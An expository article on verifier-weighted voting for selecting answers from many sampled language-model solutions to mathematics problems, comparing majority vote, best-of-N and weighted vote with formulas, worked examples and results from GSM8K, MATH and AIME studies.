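# Verifier-weighted voting in mathematics and the errors that generators and reward models share

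## Background: choosing one answer from many sampled solutions

Verifier-weighted voting is a method for choosing one answer to a mathematics problem from many solutions written by a language model, the generator. A second model or program, the verifier, scores each solution without seeing the right answer. The method adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. It combines two simpler rules, choosing the most common answer and choosing the answer from the highest-scored solution. How well it works depends heavily on which errors the verifier makes. Most verifiers are themselves language models, and researchers often train them on the generator's own solutions. A verifier that shares the generator's mistakes will add weight to a wrong answer that is already the most common.

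### Repeated sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software running it can always take the most likely token, which gives the same text every time, or draw one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. In repeated sampling, a model is given the same problem many times with the temperature above zero. A hundred runs give a hundred solutions that differ in method, in mistakes and often in their final answers. The number of samples varies a lot between studies. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) drew 40 per problem in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, while Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 in *Large Language Monkeys*.

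Each solution is a chain of reasoning that ends in a final answer. Only the final answer is counted in the vote, so a program first has to extract it. Wang and colleagues prompted their models to finish with the words "The answer is" and, for arithmetic problems, took the first number after that phrase. The program then has to group the answers. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, could do this by exact string matching because the grade-school word problems they used, GSM8K, all have integer answers. String matching fails on harder problems, because if a program treats 1/2, 0.5 and 2/4 as three different answers, the votes for the right answer split and a wrong one can win.

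Tools such as Math-Verify, a Hugging Face library, avoid this problem by parsing two expressions and testing whether they are mathematically equal. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) used it in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* to grade solutions against the reference answer, and the same test can merge votes for equivalent answers. Despite its name, Math-Verify is not a verifier in the sense above when used as a grader, because it needs the reference answer. This form of voting does not apply to problems that ask for a proof, because they have no short final answer to compare.

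### Three selection rules

The sampled solutions are $s_1,\dots,s_N$. Solution $s_i$ has final answer $a_i$ and verifier score $r(s_i)$, which is usually between 0 and 1. The symbol $\mathbb{1}[a_i=a]$ is 1 if solution $s_i$ ends in answer $a$ and 0 otherwise.

The majority vote, also known as self-consistency, ignores the scores and returns the most frequent answer:

$$\hat a_{\text{vote}}=\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_i=a]$$

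The winning answer may have far less than half of the samples, so "plurality" would be more precise than "majority". Wang and colleagues based the rule on the hypothesis that correct solutions, even when they take different routes, agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do. This is plausible if mistakes lead to many different answers, but it fails on any problem where the generator gives one particular wrong answer more often than the correct one.

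Best-of-N ignores the counts and returns the answer of the single solution that the verifier scores highest:

$$\hat a_{\text{best}}=a_{i^*},\qquad i^*=\arg\max_i r(s_i)$$

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions per problem and chose the one the verifier scored highest. With this rule, a single wrong solution that gets the top score is enough to produce a wrong answer, and drawing more samples gives the verifier more chances to make such an error.

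The weighted vote uses both sources of information:

$$\hat a_{\text{weighted}}=\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_i=a]\; r(s_i)$$

Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) proposed verifier-weighted voting in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, under the name "voting verifier", because a plain vote may fail when most solutions are wrong and a minority are sound. If the verifier gives every solution the same score, the method is equivalent to a majority vote. For users who want to see the working, Uesato and colleagues added a second stage that returns the highest-scored solution that reaches the winning answer.

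One reason to use a separate verifier is that the generator's own probabilities for its solutions didn't improve voting when Wang and colleagues used them as weights. After an adjustment for length, the weights made almost no difference (74.1% correct on GSM8K, against 74.4% for the plain count) because the model rated its different solutions about equally likely.

There are other hybrids besides the weighted vote. Cobbe and colleagues let only the top-ranked solutions vote, and found that it worked best to use the top 3 to 5 of 100 samples and about the top 30 of 3,200. Montgomery and colleagues also tested a "pessimistic" rule, which takes the mean score of each answer and subtracts a penalty that is larger for answers with fewer votes. The penalty is $\alpha \frac{\ln N}{v + 1}$, where $v$ is the answer's number of votes and $\alpha$ is a constant, which they set to 0.5.

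### A worked example

Suppose a generator solves one problem ten times, with these results.

| Final answer | Verifier scores | Votes | Sum of scores | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | .5, .4, .5, .4, .4 | 5 | 2.20 | .50 |
| 18 | .7, .6, .6, .7 | 4 | 2.60 | .70 |
| 7 | .95 | 1 | 0.95 | .95 |

The majority vote returns 12, the weighted vote 18 and best-of-N 7. In the weighted vote, 18 wins because its solutions have an average score of .65, against .44 for those that end in 12, enough to make up for having one vote fewer. A vote among only the three highest-scored solutions also returns 18, by two votes to one. The pessimistic rule returns 18 as well, with values of about .42 for 18, .37 for 7 and .25 for 12.

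The result is sensitive to small scoring errors. If each of the five scores for 12 were 0.1 higher, their total would be 2.7 and the weighted vote would choose 12, as the unweighted count does. A verifier that scores one common mistake slightly too high can cause this.

The table doesn't show which answer is right. If it is 18, using the verifier's scores corrected the majority's error. If it is 12, using them replaced a correct majority answer with a wrong one. If it is 7, the generator produced the right answer only once in ten samples, and only best-of-N selected it.

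### Problems with known answers

Researchers therefore study these rules on problems that come with an answer key. Four sets recur:

- GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues released, has about 8,500 word problems by human writers. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all.
- MATH is a harder set of 12,500 competition problems at high-school level.
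- MATH-500 is a random sample of 500 MATH test problems. It goes back to Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, who moved the other 4,500 test problems into their training data and kept these for evaluation.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a US competition paper with 15 questions, each with an integer answer from 0 to 999. Studies usually name the year, as in AIME 2025.

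With the answer key, a researcher can find every wrong consensus, meaning a problem on which the generator's most likely answer is wrong, and measure the size of the verifier's errors. A perfect verifier would score each right solution 1 and each wrong one 0, so a score of .9 for a wrong solution is a large error and a score of .2 is a small one. Grading is automatic, which matters when a study draws thousands of solutions per problem. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), for example, uses Math-Verify to grade both GSM8K and MATH-500. None of this is possible in ordinary use, where the selection rule can use only the votes and the scores.

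The answer key has modest faults of its own. Cobbe and colleagues had contractors re-solve a sample of GSM8K problems and found that 1.7% still produced disagreement, and Brown and colleagues traced one problem that their larger model never "solved" to a wrong entry in the key. A more serious limit is that the key covers only final answers. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) checked solutions with correct answers by hand and found errors in the working of a substantial share, which grew with the difficulty of the problems.

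### What a verifier takes in and puts out

An outcome reward model (ORM) takes in a problem and a complete solution and puts out one number, its estimate of the probability that the final answer is right. Its training labels come from the answer key. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from their generator, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier to predict the mark. By default they started the verifier from a copy of the generator. A common training objective is to minimise the cross-entropy loss

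$$-\big[\,y\log r+(1-y)\log(1-r)\,\big]$$

where $y$ is the mark (1 or 0) and $r$ the score. The loss is small when a right solution gets a score near 1 or a wrong one a score near 0, and it grows without limit as a confident score turns out wrong. The labels cost almost nothing, but a solution that stumbles on the right answer through bad reasoning counts as correct.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) defines a process reward model (PRM) as a model that takes the problem, the steps so far and a candidate next step, and outputs a score for that step. Answer keys don't cover intermediate steps, so the labels for those steps have to come from another source.

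Some step labels come from people. Lightman and colleagues had human labellers mark each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral and stop at the first negative one. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team chose solutions that its current PRM rated highly although the final answer was wrong, because labels on those taught the model most. As a result, 73.1% of the steps in the dataset are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are, as Agrawal and colleagues point out. Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark only the first major mistake in a solution, and treated every step before it as correct and every step from it onwards as incorrect.

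Step labels can also come from more sampling. In *Math-Shepherd*, Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023) cut a solution off after a given step, had a language model finish it eight times from there, and checked the eight final answers against the answer key. Under "hard" labelling, the step counts as good if at least one answer is right. Under "soft" labelling, its label is the fraction that are right. If three of the eight are right, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is .375. The method needs no human labellers. But it measures whether the solution can still come out right from that point, and a model can recover from a false step or fail after a sound one.

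Using a PRM in any of the rules above requires reducing its step scores to one number. For a four-step solution with scores of .9, .9, .6 and .9, the product is about .44, the minimum is .6 and the last step's score is .9. Lightman and colleagues used the product, which is the probability that every step is correct if the scores are independent probabilities. They noted that it slightly penalizes long solutions (ten steps at .95 give .60, twenty give .36), and found the minimum nearly as good, 77.6% against 78.2% in best-of-N. *Math-Shepherd* used the minimum. Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team found that the last step's score worked best for PRMs trained on labels from sampled completions. Each score from such a model is already a forecast for the whole solution, and the last forecast is based on the most information. The product and minimum did better for PRMs trained on labels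 from people or from a language model acting as judge. This choice matters in a weighted vote because it determines how much each solution counts.

ORMs and PRMs of this kind read a solution and output numbers directly. A generative verifier reads the problem and the solution, writes a critique in ordinary language, and ends with a verdict of "Yes" or "No" on whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability it gives to "Yes". In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) sampled 32 critiques for each solution and averaged the probabilities, so that an error in one critique would matter less.

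One of their examples is a GSM8K problem about a man who replaces a 60-dollar cable package with streaming services. One service costs 10 dollars, and two more cost 10 dollars each, with 20% off for the pair. The sampled solution missed the word "each", priced the pair at 8 dollars instead of 16, and reached a saving of 42 dollars instead of 34. A score-only verifier gave this solution .999. The generative verifier recalculated the price of the pair, found the mismatch and gave .0015. The example was chosen to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Critiques also take a lot of computation. In a test by Montgomery and colleagues on AIME 2025, one round of critiques on 32 solutions took about one and a half times as much computation as writing the solutions, while a small score-only verifier took 2% as much.

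### Coverage

No selection rule can return an answer that none of the samples contains. Coverage, or pass@N, is the share of problems on which at least one of N samples is correct, and it is the ceiling for all the rules here. Brown and colleagues estimate it for any number of samples $k$ from a larger pool of $N$. If $C$ solutions in the pool are correct, the chance that a random draw of $k$ includes at least one of them is

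$$1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

and coverage is the average of this over all problems. In the ten-sample example, if 18 is right, then $C=4$ and three random samples would include a correct one with probability $1-20/120$, or about 83%.

The gap between coverage and the accuracy of the chosen answers is the most that a better selection rule can gain. With eight samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, the Qwen team measured coverage of 98.1% and majority-vote accuracy of 96.7% on GSM8K, a gap of 1.4 percentage points. On OlympiadBench, a much harder set, coverage was 59.6% and majority-vote accuracy was 44.4%, a gap of 15.2 points.

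The gap between coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, and the accuracy of the selected answers can be very large. Brown and colleagues ran an older general-purpose model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 128 MATH problems. Coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from majority voting or reward models was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Almost every problem had a correct answer among its samples, but the selection methods chose a wrong one on more than half of them. Some of the correct answers were probably luck, since a model with 10,000 tries can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and a verifier that judged reasoning well would give such a solution a low score.

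## When a weighted vote corrects a wrong majority and when it strengthens it

Suppose a generator repeatedly samples solutions to one problem. Each solution ends in answer $a$ with probability $p(a)$, and the solutions that end in $a$ have a mean verifier score $r(a)$. With enough samples, these values determine which answers a majority vote and a weighted vote return. Best-of-N depends on the highest scores instead of the means, so it can return a different answer.

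### Where the two votes end up

Among $N$ solutions there are about $N\,p(a)$ votes for answer $a$, so the majority vote ends up with the modal answer, the one with the largest $p(a)$. The scores for $a$ add up to about $N\,p(a)\,r(a)$, the number of solutions times their mean score. The weighted vote therefore ends up with

$$\arg\max_a\; p(a)\,r(a)$$

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved both limits in *Inference Scaling Laws* and showed that expected accuracy approaches them exponentially fast. Their proof for the majority vote compares the most likely answer with the second most likely. If $\delta$ is the difference between their probabilities, each new sample changes the most likely answer's lead by +1, −1 or 0, and by $\delta$ on average. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that a sum of independent terms falls far from its mean, so the probability that this lead is zero or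 negative after $N$ samples is at most $e^{-N\delta^2/2}$. For the weighted vote, they used the same argument with $p(a)\,r(a)$ in place of $p(a)$.

"Exponentially fast" can still mean a lot of samples. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, derived a sharper bound for problems where a wrong answer $w$ is more likely than the correct answer $c$. The chance that a majority vote still returns $c$ is at most

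$$e^{-N\left(\sqrt{p(w)}-\sqrt{p(c)}\right)^2}$$

With $p(w)=.5$ and $p(c)=.3$, the bound is 7.9% at 100 samples and 0.6% at 200. With $p(w)=.41$ and $p(c)=.39$, it takes about 10,000 samples to bring the bound down to 8%.

For the same reason, a vote's accuracy with few samples is a poor guide to its accuracy in the limit of many samples. Suppose a generator gets one two-answer problem right 51% of the time and another 49% of the time. A vote of three is right 51.5% of the time on the first problem and 48.5% on the second, but in the limit the vote always gets the first right and the second wrong. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) shows that, across a set of two-answer problems, the mean and spread of the success rates determine the accuracy of a three-sample vote to within 12.5 percentage points at worst, but can leave its accuracy in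 the limit almost completely undetermined.

### The modal ceiling

As more samples are drawn, majority-vote accuracy on a set of problems approaches the share of problems for which the generator's most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this share the modal ceiling. When the most common answer is wrong but the generator sometimes finds the right one, drawing more samples pushes coverage (the chance that at least one sample is correct) towards 1 and the accuracy of the vote towards 0. Bay and Yearick measured the gap between coverage and vote accuracy on two public collections of sampled solutions, including one from Brown and colleagues.

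| Generator and problems | Samples per problem | Coverage | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10,000 | 1.00 | .87 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, GSM8K | 10,000 | 1.00 | .97 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 256 | .88 | .45 |

The 8-billion-parameter model produced a correct answer to every GSM8K problem at least once, but the vote still returned a wrong answer on about an eighth of them. On MATH-500, the vote stopped improving at around 64 samples. The answers there were quite concentrated. In 256 samples, the effective number of different answers, $1/\sum_a p(a)^2$, was about 13 for the median problem.

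All three generators are old and two are small, so the levels are a poor guide to current models, but the limit applies to any generator. *Best-of-∞* (2025) plots the majority-vote accuracy of a newer open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20B, on four datasets, alongside the value that accuracy approaches as $N$ grows.

The result of a vote depends as much on how the errors are spread over different wrong answers as on how many there are. A correct answer with 35% of the samples loses if the other 65% agree on one wrong answer, but wins if they split evenly over thirteen. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) proves that the success rate alone determines the outcome of a vote when there are two possible answers, but not when there are three or more. On the MATH-500 samples, the generator was right more than half the time on only 20% of problems, but the vote was correct on 45%. So in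 more than half of the problems the vote got right, it succeeded because the wrong samples were split among different answers.

Because a benchmark contains both easy and hard problems, its overall accuracy under majority voting can rise and then fall as samples are added. Suppose every problem has two possible answers. On 60% of the problems, the generator is right 90% of the time, and on the rest it is right 40% of the time. One sample gives 70% accuracy, a vote of three gives 72.4%, a vote of seven gives 71.4%, and accuracy approaches 60% as the number of votes grows. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found a similar rise and fall when GPT-3.5 voted on multiple-choice physics questions, and attributed it to the mix of problems on which voting helps and problems on which it hurts.

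### Three outcomes for a wrong majority

Now let the modal answer $w$ be wrong, let $c$ be the correct answer, and suppose no other answer is in contention. The weighted vote returns $c$ if $p(c)\,r(c)$ is larger than $p(w)\,r(w)$, which is the same as

$$\frac{r(c)}{r(w)} > \frac{p(w)}{p(c)}$$

The right-hand side is greater than 1, because $w$ is the more common answer. That leaves three cases:

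- If $r(c)/r(w)$ is above $p(w)/p(c)$, weighting corrects the majority.
- If it is between 1 and $p(w)/p(c)$, the verifier does prefer the correct solutions and weighting narrows the lead of $w$, but $w$ still wins.
- If it is below 1, the verifier prefers the wrong solutions and weighting strengthens $w$.

In the table below, $p(w)=.5$ and $p(c)=.3$, so the correct solutions need a mean score more than 1.67 times that of the wrong ones. The last column gives the chance that $c$ finishes ahead of $w$ after only five samples, assuming all solutions with the same answer get the same score and a coin flip decides ties.

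| $r(c)$, $r(w)$ | $r(c)/r(w)$ | $p(c)\,r(c)$ | $p(w)\,r(w)$ | Answer in the limit | $c$ ahead after 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no weighting | 1 | .30 | .50 | $w$ | 31% |
| .8, .4 | 2.00 | .24 | .20 | $c$ | 54% |
| .8, .7 | 1.14 | .24 | .35 | $w$ | 39% |
| .6, .9 | 0.67 | .18 | .45 | $w$ | 19% |

The verifier with scores of .8 and .7 ranks every correct solution above every solution that ends in $w$, but with many samples its scores do not change which answer wins. They help somewhat with five samples, because the correct answer then often has nearly as many votes as the wrong one.

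With scores of .6 and .9, weighting does no worse than the plain vote in the limit of many samples, since $w$ wins either way. With five samples, however, weighting removes more than a third of the cases in which the correct answer would have won the plain vote by chance. It also makes the result look more certain than it should. Between the two answers, $w$ has 62.5% of the votes but 71% of the total score, so anyone who reads the winner's share as confidence will trust a wrong answer more than under the plain vote.

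The more the wrong answer outnumbers the correct one, the better the verifier has to be to correct the vote. Scores don't go above 1, so $r(w)$ has to be below $p(c)/p(w)$ even if every correct solution scores 1. When $p(c) = .3$ and $p(w) = .5$, the limit is a lenient .6. For a hard problem where the generator reaches the right answer 1% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the limit is .025.

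If the verifier only accepts or rejects, $r(c)$ is the share of correct solutions it accepts and $r(w)$ is its false-accept rate on $w$. The weighted vote is then a vote among the accepted solutions. Chen and colleagues derived the corresponding condition, which is that the vote fails in the limit of many samples if some wrong answer is more common than the correct one among the accepted solutions. On the hard problem, even a verifier that accepts every correct solution would have to reject more than 97.5% of the solutions that end in $w$ for the correct answer to win.

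Sharper weights can make a small advantage in score large enough to change the result. If the vote adds up the fourth powers of the scores, the ratio for .8 against .7 becomes 1.71, just enough for $c$ to win. But the same change lowers the ratio for .6 against .9 from 0.67 to 0.20. Log-likelihood weights are one attempt to choose the weighting well, but any positive weight that increases with the score gives a higher-scored solution more weight. So if all solutions with the same answer get the same score, rescaling can't make a correct answer win when the verifier scores it below the modal one.

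### When weighting loses a correct majority

Weighting can also replace a correct majority answer with a wrong one. If the correct answer $c$ is the most common, a wrong answer $w$ overtakes it when $r(w)/r(c)$ is larger than $p(c)/p(w)$. For example, if $p(c)=.5$ and $p(w)=.3$, with mean scores $r(c)=.5$ and $r(w)=.9$, the weighted totals are .25 for $c$ and .27 for $w$. The weighted vote therefore returns $w$, although a plain count would have returned $c$.

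For a set of problems, the limit of the weighted vote is therefore the modal ceiling, plus the share of problems on which it corrects a wrong majority, minus the share on which it overturns a correct one. Wu and colleagues remark informally that this limit is higher than the majority vote's as long as the reward model is "better than random", meaning that it assigns higher rewards to correct solutions on average. Whether this is true depends on what the average is taken over.

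Weighting votes by verifier score is safe if, on each problem, the correct answer has a higher mean score than every wrong answer. When the correct answer is also the most common, it leads on both probability and score, so it still wins the weighted vote. Weighting can then change correctness only by fixing some wrong results. As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of weighted voting therefore approaches a limit at least as high as that of unweighted voting. The two limits are equal if every wrong answer that wins the unweighted vote leads by too much for the verifier to reverse the result.

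An average across problems isn't enough. Suppose there are two problems with two possible answers each:

| | $p(c)$ | $p(w)$ | $r(c)$ | $r(w)$ | $p(c)\,r(c)$ | $p(w)\,r(w)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | .90 | .10 | .9 | .1 | .81 | .01 |
| Problem 2 | .55 | .45 | .6 | .8 | .33 | .36 |

If we pool the solutions to both problems, correct ones score .79 on average and wrong ones .67, so the verifier is better than random. In the limit of many samples, the majority vote gets both problems right, but the weighted vote gets only the first.

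The average can mislead within a single problem too. Suppose the correct answer has probability .4 and mean score .6. One wrong answer has probability .3 and mean score .9, and the remaining .3 is spread over many other wrong answers with a mean score of .1. Wrong solutions then average .5, less than the .6 for correct ones, but the wrong answer with the high score wins the vote, .27 to .24. A verifier can be good at spotting most mistakes and still select a wrong answer because it overrates that one.

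The condition in the remark is thus too weak as stated, although it may hold often enough in practice. Wu and colleagues compared the weighted vote with the plain count for four generators on MATH-500 and GSM8K, using one process reward model as the verifier. The weighted vote did better in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 5.4 percentage points. The gains were smallest, 1.1 and 1.7 points, for Llemma-34B, which was also the model they had fine-tuned to make the verifier. Shared errors could explain the smaller gains, but Llemma-34B had only 8 samples per problem while the others had 32, so the comparison can't show whether shared errors were the cause.

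### Exact scores and partial credit

Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) proved in *Best-of-Majority* that these failures can persist even when the reward model's scores are exact. For any increasing weight function, they constructed a problem on which the weighted vote falls short of the best answer by a constant amount, however many samples it draws.

A small version of the construction has three answers. The correct one has probability .1 and true reward 1, the second has probability .4 and true reward .5, and the third has probability .5 and true reward 0. Weighting each probability by the exact reward gives totals of .10, .20 and 0, so the vote returns the second answer instead of the correct one.

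The result depends on the half marks. If an answer is simply right or wrong, exact scores are 1 and 0, and one correct solution is enough to make the weighted vote right. The theorem is therefore less damaging than it sounds for problems with a single right answer. It does describe a risk with real verifiers, which seldom give a wrong solution a score of 0. A process reward model might reasonably give 0.5 to a solution that is sound until a slip near the end. If many solutions contain the same slip, their total score can exceed that of a few correct solutions with full marks.

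### Best-of-N and the highest scores

As the number of samples grows, best-of-N converges on the answer that can produce the highest scores, and the mean score $r(a)$ plays no direct part. Nguyen and colleagues analysed verifiers whose scores for each answer follow a normal distribution, and found that with enough samples, the answer with the widest spread of scores wins, regardless of its mean.

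For example, suppose a verifier's scores are unbounded and normally distributed, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for correct solutions, and a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for solutions that end in $w$. A typical correct solution scores much higher. But a score of 3.5 is three standard deviations above both means, and solutions that end in $w$ are more likely to exceed any score above that. If both answers are equally common, $c$ will win about 85% of the time with a hundred samples, but $w$ will almost always win with a hundred thousand. Real scores often have an upper limit, so the theorem is only a rough model of them, but the danger from one rare, overrated solution doesn't depend on the normal distribution.

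For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a simpler account. The rule there picks an accepted solution at random, and it fails if there is none. If a sample is correct with probability $p$, and the verifier accepts correct solutions at rate $\tau$ and wrong ones at rate $f$, the chance of success works out as

$$\frac{\tau p}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^N\right],\qquad s=\tau p+f(1-p)$$

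The bracket is the chance that the verifier accepts anything, and the fraction in front is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. With few samples, the main difficulty is finding a correct solution, so the verifier's false accepts matter little. As the number of samples grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the fraction becomes the ceiling. For $\tau=.9$ and $f=.05$, a problem that the generator solves 10% of the time has a ceiling of 67%, and ten samples already reach 51%. With the same verifier error rates, a problem it solves 1% of the time has a ceiling of 15%.

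A weighted vote with that verifier can do much better. On the 10% problem, correct solutions contribute .09 to the total and wrong ones .045, so $c$ wins in the limit even if all the wrong solutions agree. On the 1% problem, the totals are .009 and .0495. $c$ loses if the wrong solutions agree, but if they split evenly over ten answers with the same false-accept rate, each answer gets .00495 and $c$ wins. Counting agreement helps here because the accepted wrong solutions are spread over several answers, while the accepted correct ones all give the same answer.

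Best-of-N can also succeed where the weighted vote fails. If the mean scores are .8 for $c$ and .7 for $w$, with little variation around them, best-of-N returns $c$ while the weighted vote still returns $w$. Best-of-N returns $c$ whenever the highest score for $c$ exceeds the highest score for $w$, even by a small margin.

There is also a disagreement about how suboptimal best-of-N is in theory. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that with an imperfect reward model, the shortfall in true reward can grow as $N$ increases, and that in practice one may not know at what $N$ this starts for a given problem. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) responds by measuring how often the chosen response beats a competing one, and finds that best-of-N is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate. The change of measure matters for mathematics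 because, when responses are only right or wrong, expected reward is a special case of win rate. Both results concern worst cases, so neither establishes which rule will do best with a particular verifier.

Di and colleagues proposed a compromise that drops every answer below a minimum share of the samples and then picks the remaining answer with the highest score. This removes rare, overrated answers and ignores the vote margin among the common ones. In their experiments, an answer's score was the mean over its solutions, so the rule would return $c$ if $c$ scored .8 and $w$ scored .7, and $w$ if $c$ scored .6 and $w$ scored .9. On MATH-500, with 500 samples per problem from Qwen3-4B and a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, the rule reached between 86.0% and 87.4% depending on the threshold, compared with 86.4% for the majority vote and 83.6% for best-of-N. The improvement over the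 majority vote is at most five of the 500 problems. On AIME 2024, the accuracy of best-of-N tended to fall as they increased the number of samples from 100 to 2,000.

### Three things called correlation

Whether a weighted vote helps depends on how $r(w)$ compares with $r(c)$ on the problems where $w$ is common. Researchers often describe this in terms of correlated errors, but they also use "correlation" for at least two other things, and measurements of one are not evidence about another.

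A vote on a wrong consensus fails because the model's most likely answer is wrong, not because its samples influence each other. Under ordinary sampling, each attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution, so for a problem of given difficulty to the model, one failure should not make the next more likely. Bay and Yearick checked this with five separate runs of Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500, with 256 samples per problem in each, and estimated a correlation of about 0.0007.

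A second kind comes from differences in difficulty. Pick a problem at random and let a model attempt it twice. The two attempts tend to succeed or fail together, simply because some problems are easy for the model and others hard. Bay and Yearick put this correlation $\rho$ at .41 to .61 for two Llama-3 models on GSM8K and MATH. To estimate a model's average accuracy on a benchmark, $n$ samples per problem are worth only

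$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, which never exceeds $1/\rho$. Ten thousand samples per problem are worth about two, and anyone who wants a better estimate should add problems instead. It would be easy to misread this as a claim that ten thousand votes on a problem count as two votes. They don't: on any one problem the draws are independent, and ten thousand of them identify the modal answer almost with certainty unless the top two are very close.

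Unlike the correlations above, shared errors link the generator to the verifier. They exist to the extent that the verifier gives high scores to the particular wrong answers the generator prefers, so that $r(w)$ is high where $p(w)$ is high. Neither correlation measures this, since shared errors can be severe when samples are independent and absent when difficulty varies widely. Bay and Yearick assume an accurate verifier and state that an imperfect one adds a separate ceiling, which their $\rho$ leaves out.

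Nor does an overall error rate capture them. Take the problem with $p(w)=.5$ and $p(c)=.3$ again, and let four other wrong answers have probability .05 each. Three verifiers each accept 80% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, but they make their false accepts in different places:

| False accepts | Accepts $w$ | Accepts the other wrong answers | Total for $c$ | Total for $w$ | Answer in the limit |
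|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mostly on rare mistakes | 16% | 100% | .24 | .08 | $c$ |
| spread evenly | 40% | 40% | .24 | .20 | $c$ |
| all on the common mistake | 56% | 0% | .24 | .28 | $w$ |

A benchmark that reported only the two acceptance rates would rank these verifiers equally. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a language model that receives an answer from an outside source and may adopt it. Among sources with the same error rate, the most harmful is the one whose errors all fall on the wrong answer that the receiving model already rates most plausible. *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (2026) also measures verifiers that lower accuracy, in votes among samples from one model.

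Drawing more samples doesn't help with a shared error, because it only brings the totals closer to $p(a)\,r(a)$. Asking the same verifier to check each solution several times has much the same limitation, because repeated checks of one solution are not independent, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* points out. They can average out the noise in a score, but they don't change $r(w)$.

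## The case for weighting votes by a trained verifier

A vote count measures how many separate attempts reached an answer but ignores their working, which a verifier scores one attempt at a time. Supporters of the weighted vote argue that a rule using both should beat a rule using only one, because the two fail in different ways. A plain count fails when one mistake is common, while best-of-N fails when the verifier overrates a single solution. Adding up the scores for each answer averages out some of the verifier's noise and discounts an answer that many attempts reached by poor reasoning.

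Li and colleagues give an example from GSM8K. Mark buys three packs of old trading cards at 1,800 dollars each. He finds one card worth 4,000 dollars, another worth 1,000, and 30 more worth 50 each on average, and the problem asks for his profit. The plain vote returned 6,500, the value of the cards before subtracting the 5,400 dollars he paid. The verifier scored a solution with that answer at .623. It scored a solution that subtracted the price and reached 1,100 at .912, and the weighted vote returned 1,100. If those scores are typical of their answers, the weighted vote corrects the error only when 6,500 has less than 1.46 times as many votes as 1,100.

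If scores and counts are different evidence, a verifier that does worse than the vote when it chooses alone could still improve the vote when its scores are used as weights. Experiments can test this prediction.

### Early results on grade-school problems

Cobbe and colleagues trained verifiers for GSM8K in 2021, before self-consistency was a named method, and their baseline was a single solution from a fine-tuned model. They used GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They trained each generator for only two passes over the data, because longer training made its solutions less varied, and a verifier needs a varied set to choose from. With the full training set, a 6B generator and a 6B verifier together did slightly better than one solution from the fine-tuned 175B model. Adding the verifier thus improved performance about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size, but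 it didn't help when the training set was small.

The same experiments showed the weakness of best-of-N. For the 6B models, accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggested that a larger pool eventually includes solutions that the verifier wrongly scores highly, and that this risk outweighs the benefit of more search. Letting several of the top-ranked solutions vote raised accuracy further, so agreement among solutions provided information beyond the top score.

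Cobbe and colleagues found that a verifier trained to give a score after every token ended up better than one that scored only the finished solution, perhaps because it had to judge the reasoning along the way instead of memorising answers. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They took this as a sign that verifiers may often rely on fairly coarse heuristics. If so, verification may take little compute, but the verifier may not be checking the mathematics.

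Li and colleagues then compared all three rules. They drew 100 solutions per problem, 20 from each of five prompts, and scored them with DeBERTa, a text-classification model with a different design from the GPT-3 generators. They had fine-tuned DeBERTa on sampled solutions to only 1,000 training questions. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems each rule got right.

| Generator | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Weighted vote |
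|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 21.3 | 27.0 | 30.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 61.3 | 62.7 | 68.9 |
| code-davinci-002 | 80.0 | 65.9 | 82.3 |

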